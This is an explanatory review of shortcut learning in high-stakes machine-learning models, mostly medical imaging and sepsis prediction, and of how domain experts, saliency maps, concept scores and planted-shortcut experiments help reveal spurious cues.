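# Expert review for shortcut learning in high-stakes AI models

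## What shortcut learning is and what a reviewing expert looks at

A machine-learning model that reads X-rays or flags suspicious payments learns from past cases that people have labelled. Training rewards the model for matching those labels, so it can come to rely on any feature of the input that helps it do so, even one unrelated to the disease or the fraud. One model for detecting pneumonia on X-rays learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe this and many similar cases as shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

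Expert review is one way to look for such rules. Domain experts inspect the model's decisions and judge whether the evidence behind them is sound. These experts are people qualified in the task the model performs, such as radiologists, fraud analysts or caseworkers, rather than the engineers who build it.

Shortcut learning is also commonly called the Clever Hans effect, after a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to the questioner's posture. It gave 50 right answers out of 56 when it could see the questioner and 2 out of 35 when it could not. Delzer and Bender (2026) list several more names in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* and complain that researchers mostly cite work from their own community, which makes the literature hard to search.

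### Shortcuts and the cues behind them

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training and test data but fails, or does harm, where people intend to use the model. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network they trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned position instead of shape. Both rules fitted the training pictures equally well, so knowledge of which rule the network's makers wanted has to come from outside the data.

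Behind many shortcuts lies a spurious cue: an input feature that predicts the label in the data without a meaningful link to the thing in question. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal version. Split the input into a core part c and a spurious part s, and write y for the label. In the training data the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, which amounts to

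P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c).

Where people deploy the model, that extra information is gone:

P(y | c, s) = P(y | c).

By one of several definitions, a model that relies on s has learned a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no unified definition and gives two. The generalisation definition says a shortcut is a feature that gives high accuracy only on data like the training data. The causal definition says it is a feature that does not cause the label, so the link between them may break when circumstances change. A feature can fit the second definition without fitting the first. A chest drain, for example, has no causal role in a disease but can still predict it in every hospital in the country.

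### The chest drain, in numbers

In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The standard treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Many images labeled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients doctors have already diagnosed and treated.

Suppose a collection of 1,000 X-rays shows 500 collapsed lungs and 500 healthy ones. A drain appears in 90% of the X-rays of collapsed lungs and in 10% of the healthy ones, since a patient may have a drain for another reason, such as fluid.

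| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Healthy lung | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The rule "drain means collapsed lung" classifies 450 + 450 = 900 images correctly, an accuracy of 90%. It also misses all 50 collapsed lungs without a drain, and those patients are the ones who still need a diagnosis.

An ordinary held-out test does not reveal this. Developers set aside a random part of the collection, train the model on the rest and then score it on the held-out part. If they hold out 200 images, about 90 of the 100 collapsed lungs among them will show a drain, and the rule will again score about 90%. The test only checks whether the rule holds for more data from the same source. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, count such random splits among the causes of the problem, since they preserve the same biases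 in the training and test data. The test can even steer developers towards the shortcut. A model that examined the lung itself and was right 85% of the time, with or without a drain, would find 42 or 43 of the 50 undrained cases but would score lower overall than the drain rule.

Accuracy can also stay high after release. If 1,000 people without a drain arrive at an emergency department and 100 of them have a collapsed lung, the rule labels all 1,000 healthy. It is 90% accurate but misses all 100 collapsed lungs.

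Real models combine the drain with other features, so they do worse on patients without drains but don't fail completely. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a radiologist who looked through a model's errors and noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain, although 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, and guessing gives 0.5.

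Testing at a second hospital, the usual remedy, works poorly for this cue because doctors there use drains too. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained models on one public collection and tested them on another, where the AUC was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without. On the first collection, a sixfold increase in training images narrowed the gap only from about 10 points to 8.

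The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found drains in fewer than half of the collapsed-lung images in a different sample from the collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found only a small gap, 0.840 versus 0.812, in a newer model that learned from both images and text. However, that study relied partly on automatic drain labels, and three of the five images that the researchers inspected were labelled "no drain" but contained one.

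### Why telling cues from evidence takes domain knowledge

Once someone suspects that the model relies on the drain, they can easily check by scoring the model separately on patients with and without one. But the collections had no labels for drains, and someone had to think of checking for them. Seeing the tube takes little training. Two data science students with no background in medical imaging labelled drains for Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues. Medical knowledge is needed to understand that the tube is a treatment, that it comes after the diagnosis, and that untreated collapsed lungs are the dangerous ones.

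Other cues are harder to judge because they are partly legitimate. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that ignored sex or skin tone might do worse for patients. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) treat such an attribute's influence as the sum of real biology and a shortcut. They try to separate the two by training many versions of a model that encode the attribute with varying strength. If stronger encoding goes with more unfairness, they infer a shortcut. For fluid around the lungs, they found a weak link of this kind with age (a rank correlation of −0.22, where a negative value means that stronger encoding went with more unfairness). The correlation strengthened to −0.67 when they deliberately widened the age gap between sick and healthy patients in the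 training data.

Their acne example gave the opposite result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much less sensitive to acne in older people. Changing how strongly the model encoded age made no systematic difference to the unfairness, even though all of this looks like a shortcut. Even this method requires human judgment, because Brown and colleagues count an influence as a shortcut only if it fails to improve performance "considerably", and the user has to decide how much that is.

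A harmful cue is a different problem because it should not drive the decision even if it truly predicts the label and continues to do so. The standard example is using past spending to measure medical need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examines a widely used program that selected patients for extra help by predicting their health care costs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, those with a given risk score were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program was designed to predict cost, so predicting it more accurately would not have fixed the problem. Recognizing that cost was the wrong thing to predict took someone who knew why costs differ between patients.

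### Three moments of review

Experts can review a model during training, before release or in use. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), a set of principles from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), calls for expertise from several disciplines throughout a product's life. Experts' options for dealing with a shortcut differ considerably between these stages.

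During training, experts can correct labels or mark cues the model should ignore, and engineers can use those corrections in the next round. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists feature selection, labelling and the search for possible biases as work for clinicians. But the version experts inspect may never be used on patients, and the model can learn a new shortcut when retraining removes an old one.

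Before release, the model is not changing, so reviewers can take their time testing it on a chosen sample with known answers. They can fill that sample with difficult cases, such as collapsed lungs that have not been drained. They then decide whether to release the model, restrict its use or send it back. Under the 2025 principles, developers should keep test data independent of training data in patients, sites and data acquisition. Meeting that requirement would not reveal that a model relies on drains, since new patients at a new site have drains too. Under a separate principle, test plans should consider confounding factors, which would reveal the problem if someone on the team identifies drains as one.

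Once the model is in use, the expert usually reviews one case at a time, often in a hurry and before anyone knows the true answer. The expert can override the model's recommendation, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this less likely. The IMDRF draft warns that such over-reliance may develop slowly and go unnoticed during both testing and early use. Unlike review at the earlier two stages, review at this stage can pick up cues that did not exist when the developers tested the model, such as the marks of a newly bought scanner.

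### What the expert may see

At the least, the expert sees the input, the model's output and perhaps a confidence score. The expert can learn little about the model's rule from one decision, but may learn more from a long run of errors. The radiologist found the drains by reading errors.

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most influenced the model's output, usually with a coloured overlay. If the colour covers the tube, the expert can suspect that the model is using it as a shortcut. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, point out that some cues overlap with the relevant tissue, and that others, such as a slight shift in brightness between scanners, have no location to mark.

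A counterfactual image is a realistic version of an input, altered to change the model's prediction. The expert compares the two images and judges whether the difference should matter. For example, erasing a chest drain should not change the prediction from "collapsed" lung to "healthy". *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that an auditor needs an image that is close to the original more than one that looks convincing, because a program that generates convincing images may introduce changes that reflect its own tendencies rather than the classifier's.

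Concept scores measure how strongly a model's output depends on a feature named in advance. Researchers collect images with and without the feature, find the direction in the model's internal activations that separates the two groups, and measure how the output changes as the activations move in that direction. Pahde and colleagues also use such directions to rank images by how likely they are to contain a cue, so an expert can check the most likely ones first.

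Influential training examples are the past cases that most affected the model's output for the present case. Software estimates how that output would change if the model had trained without them. If nearly all of them show drains, an expert has reason to investigate whether the model relies on drains, even if the new image shows none.

Software can also cluster cases that the model treats alike and flag the clusters where it performs unusually well or badly. The expert then looks for what the cases in a flagged cluster share. Olesen and colleagues identified heart-monitor cables this way as a likely cue for a different lung condition. An odd cluster is only a candidate shortcut. Pahde and colleagues stress that unusual behaviour may be medically valid but rarely needed.

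A language model can generate a written explanation of how it reached its answer. The expert can check this explanation as they would a colleague's notes, asking whether the findings are really there and whether they support the conclusion. But the explanation is also model output, and it may leave out the cue that determined the answer. Only experiments can show how much any of these aids helps people find shortcuts.

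### What different studies can answer

Such experiments are still uncommon. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that most current machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report nor test for shortcut learning.

Case reports can establish that a particular model relied on a particular cue, but not how many other cues its reviewers overlooked. Researchers who plant a shortcut in the training data know what it is, so they can measure whether an explanation leads people to it. In a specialist audit, domain experts inspect a trained model using set questions and a fixed sample of cases. This shows what they find when nobody knows beforehand which shortcuts the model uses. Training experiments test whether the experts' corrections change what the model does.

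Trials on clinicians and analysts test whether people notice a biased model while doing their normal work. Researchers stress-test language models by altering or removing evidence and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Studies of live systems can show how many decisions experts manage to review and what can be learned from their overrides. How much anyone can reconstruct later depends on the decision record, the stored account of a single decision from the input and model version to the human action and eventual outcome.

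## Shortcuts found in individual models

Researchers have found shortcuts in various medical models. Two of these, a hospital sepsis alert and the cost-based program that selected patients for extra help, were being used on patients at the time. The rest were research models, and researchers had built several of them to test whether models of that kind rely on shortcuts.

### Marks in the picture

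During 2020 many teams reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek, medical students who were also doing doctorates in computer science at the University of Washington, doubted the results because the training X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from one source and those of patients without it came from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, even the style of the lettering on the images, would therefore separate the two groups perfectly.

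DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested this suspicion in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, other teams had published instructions for building their models but not the trained models, so the researchers had to rebuild them. They audited hundreds of versions. They trained the models on 408 COVID-19 X-rays, gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital.

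DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources as the training data, but only 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Guessing gives 0.5, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, so it could not be explained by Spanish patients who had the disease but no visible signs of it.

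Saliency maps, which suggest what a model is using, highlighted the lungs in some X-rays and, in others, the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. To test the effect of the letters, the team swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The model's estimated odds of disease for the X-ray without COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to roughly even. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had such a large effect. These figures come from a single pair of images, so they show how large the effect can be but not how often it changes a diagnosis.

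The Spanish data revealed a problem but did not show how much of the remaining 0.76 came from detecting disease. DeGrave and Janizek found that a network can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the body, about as well at a new hospital as at the old one. Patients' positions also differed between the COVID-19 and other images in a similar way in both collections. A model that relies on such cues therefore keeps part of its accuracy on new data without being any better at detecting disease. The team had also expected fewer shortcuts in models trained on the Spanish images, since the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, but those models did even worse on outside data, falling from 0.995 to 0.70. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

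These detectors probably affected few patients. DeGrave told the university's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the published models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether the hospitals used it for care or only for research.

In skin photographs, the cue can be obvious to anyone who looks. In one widely used public collection, 46% of the 19,298 images of harmless lesions show a coloured patch used for colour calibration, while none of the 2,506 images of cancers do. Other researchers had already reported that classifiers rely on the patches. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect by removing patches from images of harmless lesions and pasting patches next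 to cancers.

Nauta and colleagues removed each patch by having a second network replace it with artificial skin. A grey box would have been simpler, but the training images had no grey boxes, so the classifier's output might have changed just because the image was strange. They checked separately that the artificial skin did not itself affect the output. They also pasted patches onto images of cancers and discarded those in which the patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 of 492. The patches caused the classifier to label significantly more of these cancers harmless. An ordinary test on the same collection could not show this, because no cancer image in it contains a patch. The classifier was a standard research network, and the team reports that retraining it on images without patches removed the shortcut.

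Surgical ink can cause the opposite error. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier finding that a network for distinguishing moles from melanomas rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when there were skin markings beside them. Its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, dropped significantly. Doctors may be more likely to mark lesions that worry them, in which case ink would predict cancer in the training data.

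### Traces of the hospital's routine

Other cues have no particular location in the image. Some of the researchers who had found that a pneumonia model was recognising hospitals later studied hip fractures. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a model to detect fractures using 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They also trained models to predict 19 other things from the same images, including the patient's age, the scanner and whether a doctor had marked the X-ray order as a priority. All of these models did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner and 0.79 for priority, compared with 0.78 for fracture.

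Many of these facts also predict fractures, because hospitals handle a patient with a likely fracture differently from one with a chronic ache. A model that used only information about how the hospital handled the case reached an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

To find out whether the fracture model relied on such information, the team built new test sets. They paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that didn't, taken from a patient whose recorded facts were as similar as possible. Those facts could then no longer separate the two groups, so only a model that detected the fracture itself would still do well.

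| Facts on which the two groups matched | AUC of the fracture model |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus scanner, department, priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than guessing. Matching only on age and sex, as some earlier X-ray studies did, would have made the model appear sound.

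The same test gave quite a different result for another group's hip-fracture model, which had an AUC of 0.99 both before and after matching. That group had cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, kept far more detail and trained on about twice as many images, of which a larger share showed fractures. Badgeley and colleagues had only 572 fracture images to train on and had shrunk them heavily, because they wanted to compare many models quickly rather than build the best one. Their result may reflect a weak model with little to learn from more than it reflects fracture detection in general. But fewer facts about the second group's patients were available for matching, so its model faced a somewhat easier test.

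Badgeley and colleagues describe a further problem, which applies even to a cue that holds in every hospital. A radiologist who reads the model's score usually also knows that the patient has fallen and is in pain. If the score already reflects those facts, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence counts them twice. The team simulated this with a simple statistical formula in place of the radiologist. Combining the score with the patient's details as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that used the image and the details together. The loss was small, but a radiologist cannot know how large it is for a particular patient.

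The same kind of overlap turned up in the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals were using. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. The health-records company Epic Systems released the model in 2018. It calculates a risk score for each hospital patient every 20 minutes so that staff can act early. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined its scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre between 2018 and 2020. About 5% of the patients developed sepsis.

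The model's AUC was 0.87 over the whole stay. That figure includes scores from after patients had met the formal criteria for sepsis, when a warning comes too late. The AUC was 0.62 when only scores from before that moment were counted. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had already ordered a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids before the criteria were met. The AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when only scores from before the first such order were counted. By then the model had flagged 20% of the sepsis cases at the hospital's alert threshold, and 95% of the patients it flagged never developed sepsis.

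The likely explanation is that the model's inputs reflect doctors' own suspicions. For example, it uses antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". An order for antibiotics does predict sepsis, and would do so in any hospital. Relying on it is still a shortcut here because the hospital wanted the model to warn doctors who don't yet suspect anything, and the rule fails at that task.

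A rival explanation is that any model does worse early in a stay, when the record contains little data. Kamran and colleagues compared the Epic model with a simple one of their own that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the shortage of early data caused the simple model's drop, it could account for more than half of the Epic model's drop. The study also covered only one medical centre. Epic disputed the study's conclusion. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had studied the same model in different clinical workflows and had published on its benefits for patients.

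In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it over 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors first acted, so it seems to depend much less than the original on doctors' suspicions. But Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had at some point ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so the figures leave out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who had the most to gain from a warning. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

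### The machine that took the picture

Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound tissue makes as it absorbs the light. The technique is young and studies are small, so researchers have a strong reason to pool images from several hospitals. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examined four machines of one type and found that each left its own traces in the images, such as streaks from broken sensors and rings of electrical noise. Pooling may therefore not be safe even when every hospital has the same type of machine, though researchers might reasonably assume it is.

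The team then used calf images from 295 people, all produced by two of the machines. Roughly half of the people had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs. Even after the researchers corrected several known faults, which removed much of their visible effect, a network could tell the two machines apart with an AUC of 1.0. It still reached 0.98 on squares of tissue 3 millimetres wide, about 1% of the image, when given all the laser's wavelengths. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77. A model trained to detect the disease could therefore use differences between the machines as an easy cue if one machine had scanned more of the patients with the disease.

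In the original data, about half of the people scanned on each machine were ill, so the machine was of little use for predicting illness. Bender and colleagues created a link between machine and illness by selecting subsets of the images, and measured it with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one determines the other. Models trained on subsets with a coefficient of 0 did about equally well on every test set. Those trained at −0.5 did well when the test images had the same link, and steadily worse as it weakened and reversed. At the extremes, the models' predictions depended on the machine alone, and saliency maps highlighted noise above the skin, where there is no tissue.

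Bias was already measurable at 0.25. If there were equal numbers of sick and healthy people and each machine produced half the scans, that value would mean that one machine had scanned 62.5% of the sick people and 37.5% of the healthy people. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance in a small study, or because one hospital treats more severe cases. The work is partly an experiment with a planted shortcut, although the traces themselves occurred naturally. The two machines were slightly different versions of the same model, so identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

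Members of the same group had earlier found a similar effect for the patient's sex. In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025), a network could tell men from women on calf images with an AUC of 0.75. When all the sick people in the training data were men, the disease model's AUC fell by 0.21 on a test set with equal shares of sick men and women. The whole study had 147 people, so the margins of error are wide. Bender and colleagues judged the machine to be the stronger source of bias in their data. No hospital was using any of these models.

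### How the shortcuts came to light

The most direct way to find a shortcut is to read the model's rules. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model for predicting death from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as low risk. The researchers noticed because they had a version whose rules a person could read. Past pneumonia patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals treated them so intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients that treatment. A doctor who reads the rule sees the mistake at once, but could not detect it from an accuracy figure.

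Experts can only read a model if they have access to it, however. The original Epic model was a logistic regression, a simple type of model that gives each input a weight and adds up the results. A sepsis specialist with the full list of inputs and weights could have questioned the role of antibiotics before any hospital switched the model on. But the model was proprietary, so Kamran and colleagues had to work from the timing of its scores.

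Image models have no readable rules, and the search for shortcuts usually began with a suspicion about the data. DeGrave and Janizek became suspicious when they learned how other teams had assembled their datasets. The hip-fracture team had seen a similar problem before. Anyone could have spotted the coloured patches by comparing harmless lesions with cancers instead of just looking at one image after another. In these cases, knowing how doctors and hospitals produce the data mattered at least as much as skill in reading an X-ray. In their interview with Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that clinicians help design such studies and identify the confounding factors a model might use.

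A drop in performance on new data is the most noticeable sign of a shortcut, and spotting it requires no medical knowledge. Such a drop helped confirm the suspicion about the COVID-19 detectors. But it does not identify the cue, and it can understate the problem when part of the shortcut still works at the new hospital. The hip-fracture model's performance held steady until the researchers matched patients on many factors besides age and sex.

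That kind of test depends on records. The hip-fracture study needed the scanner, department and order priority for each image. Badgeley and colleagues point out that the largest public X-ray collections lack this information, so researchers who use only those collections cannot repeat the test. The sepsis study needed the time of every score and order, and was possible because the medical centre had routinely stored the scores. Researchers could see the cost-based program's disparity between Black and White patients only by comparing its scores with separate information about the patients' health.

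None of these accounts credits the discovery to a clinician using the model on patients. The problem might be hard to notice that way because, as Janizek told the Allen School, a system can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and "problems only become clear once you look at many images".

### Shortcuts that nobody noticed

Most of these cases began with someone looking for a particular cue or weakness in the data. A model that passes such a test rarely gets its own paper, and the second hip-fracture model was reported only because it served as a comparison. The share of published models found to use shortcuts is therefore very weak evidence of how common shortcuts are among the models that hospitals use.

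The tests also have limits. Matching removes the influence only of recorded facts, and pasting in a patch or a letter tests only that patch or letter. DeGrave and colleagues tried to search more broadly with a network that turned X-rays without COVID-19 into X-rays that resembled those with it, and vice versa. It changed the lungs, but also the lettering and the edges of the image. People still had to examine the altered images and decide which changes had nothing to do with disease, and they would have missed any change too slight to see.

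The photoacoustic images suggest that this is a real possibility. The researchers knew the machines well and had removed much of the visible difference between them, but a network could still identify which machine had taken each picture. They could check its answers because they knew the source of every picture. For a model in ordinary use, nobody has a complete list of the cues it relies on, so nobody knows what fraction of them people have found.

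## Experiments in which the shortcut was planted

Researchers can plant a shortcut so that they know in advance what a reviewer should find. They add a cue to the training examples of one class, train a model on the altered data and confirm that the cue changes its answers. Then they generate explanations of the model and test whether these reveal the cue.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used this design to resolve a contradiction between earlier findings. Several researchers had used explanations to expose shortcuts, such as a model's use of background snow to recognise wolves. But users struggled to find a model's faults when other researchers gave them explanations. Adebayo and colleagues point out that in many of the successful cases the researchers already knew or suspected the cue. They wanted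 to know whether explanations would help an engineer who receives a finished model and does not know that it relies on, say, a hospital's tag.

### Making a model rely on a known cue

The team used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, grading arthritis on knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They added one of three cues to the images of a single class: a small text tag like those hospitals put on X-rays, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to every image from the pre-puberty group.

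A model could still ignore the cue, so the team measured how much each one relied on it. Write f(x) for the class that the model assigns to image x, and j for the class that carried the cue in training. The "spurious score" is

P( f(x with cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j ).

The score is the share of images that switch to class j when the cue is added, among images without the cue that the model does not assign to class j. For example, if the model places 1,000 untagged hand X-rays outside the pre-puberty group and 900 of them switch into it once the tag is added, the score is 0.9. The team counted a model as reliant if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

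### What the explanations revealed

The team made saliency maps with four methods and compared them using a standard measure of visual similarity. On this measure, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons:

- **Known-cue detection** compares the reliant model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
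- **Cause for concern** compares the reliant and normal models' maps of an image without the cue. A high value is bad, because a reviewer who saw only such images would have no reason for suspicion.
- **False alarm** compares the two models' maps of an image with the cue. A high value is bad, because the map looks much the same whether or not the model uses the cue.

The results for the hand X-rays were as follows. One method, guided backpropagation, behaved differently from the other three.

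| Measure | Tag, three methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. They also partly marked tags that the model did not use. The similarity between the normal model's maps and the ideal map of the tag was 0.46 to 0.61 for hands and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. Colour over a tag is therefore not enough to conclude that the model uses it.

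The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. But by their own scale, three of the four methods produced maps that were only weakly similar, so the two models' maps differed even on images without the tag. To use that difference, a reviewer would need a normal model for comparison, which most reviewers don't have, and would need to know how much the maps of two normal models differ.

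Concept scores exposed the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them by name, but not the blur. The team also scored six parts of the hand that radiologists use to judge bone age, such as the wrist. They could not distinguish the model that relied on the shortcut from the normal one using only those scores. However, concept scores raised no false alarms about normal models.

Influential training examples worked in a similar way. For a tagged image, the reliant model's most influential examples included more tagged images, but someone first had to choose a tagged image to explain. The examples could also mislead, because people often take it as a good sign when the most influential examples belong to the same class as the image, and this happened more often in the reliant models.

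Confirming a suspected cue is thus much easier than finding an unknown one. A reviewer who suspects a cue can choose images that contain it and check the explanation for the associated class, whereas an unknown cue first has to appear in the images they happen to review. If 5% of images contain the cue and the reviewer looks at 20, the chance that none of them shows it is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A reviewer would see the coloured patches almost immediately, since they appear in almost half of one collection's images of harmless skin lesions. The cause-for-concern measure describes the worst case, in which the reviewer never sees an image with the cue.

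### What people did with the explanations

The team also ran a blinded study with 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, while 52 had no familiarity with the subject. They looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions, in most cases with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team warned a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious cues. The median ratings were:

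| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the model that relied on the shortcut. This is probably because a concept score names the cue and gives it a number, so the user doesn't have to spot it in a picture.

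Explanations had some effect even without a warning. Unwarned people who saw them gave the reliant model a 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these differences as statistically significant. Participants shown influential examples may have been more cautious in general, since they also gave the normal model a 3. Those shown saliency maps or concept scores rated the reliant model below the normal one, but not low enough to stop its release. The ratings are also rough. Warned people who saw only predictions preferred the reliant model to the normal one, and the study spread its participants over 16 combinations of model, explanation and warning.

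The participants were not domain experts, and identifying dog breeds is a low-stakes task. Experts might do better because they know how their data are produced. For example, the researchers who studied hip fractures suspected the hospital's routine without being warned. Adebayo and colleagues write that deciding whether a cue is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

But a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the participants' failure, since anyone can see that a stripe has nothing to do with a dog's breed. Expertise also doesn't change whether a saliency map marks a blur. The findings about the explanations therefore probably apply to medicine better than the ratings do. Audits by specialists, and trials in which biased output misled clinicians, give more direct evidence about experts.

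### Training a classifier to read the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that these measures' values are not comparable across types of explanation and have no clear point at which an explanation is worthless. To demonstrate this, they made artificial saliency maps for simple drawings of hearts and ovals. Known-cue detection scored a perfect map at 1.000 and random noise at 0.965. However, the weakness depends on the images, since Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between pictures of random noise.

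Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a classifier. The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, and the cues were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each cue, the team trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to distinguish the two groups using explanations of 70 models from each, then tested it on the other 30 from each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. The first number in each cell is for flat shapes and the second is for three-dimensional ones.

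| Cue | Saliency maps | Influential training examples | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| Stripe | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Noise | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. With the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on saliency maps of cue-free images from unrelated classes. According to Cardozo and colleagues, these maps contain no obvious sign that a person could use.

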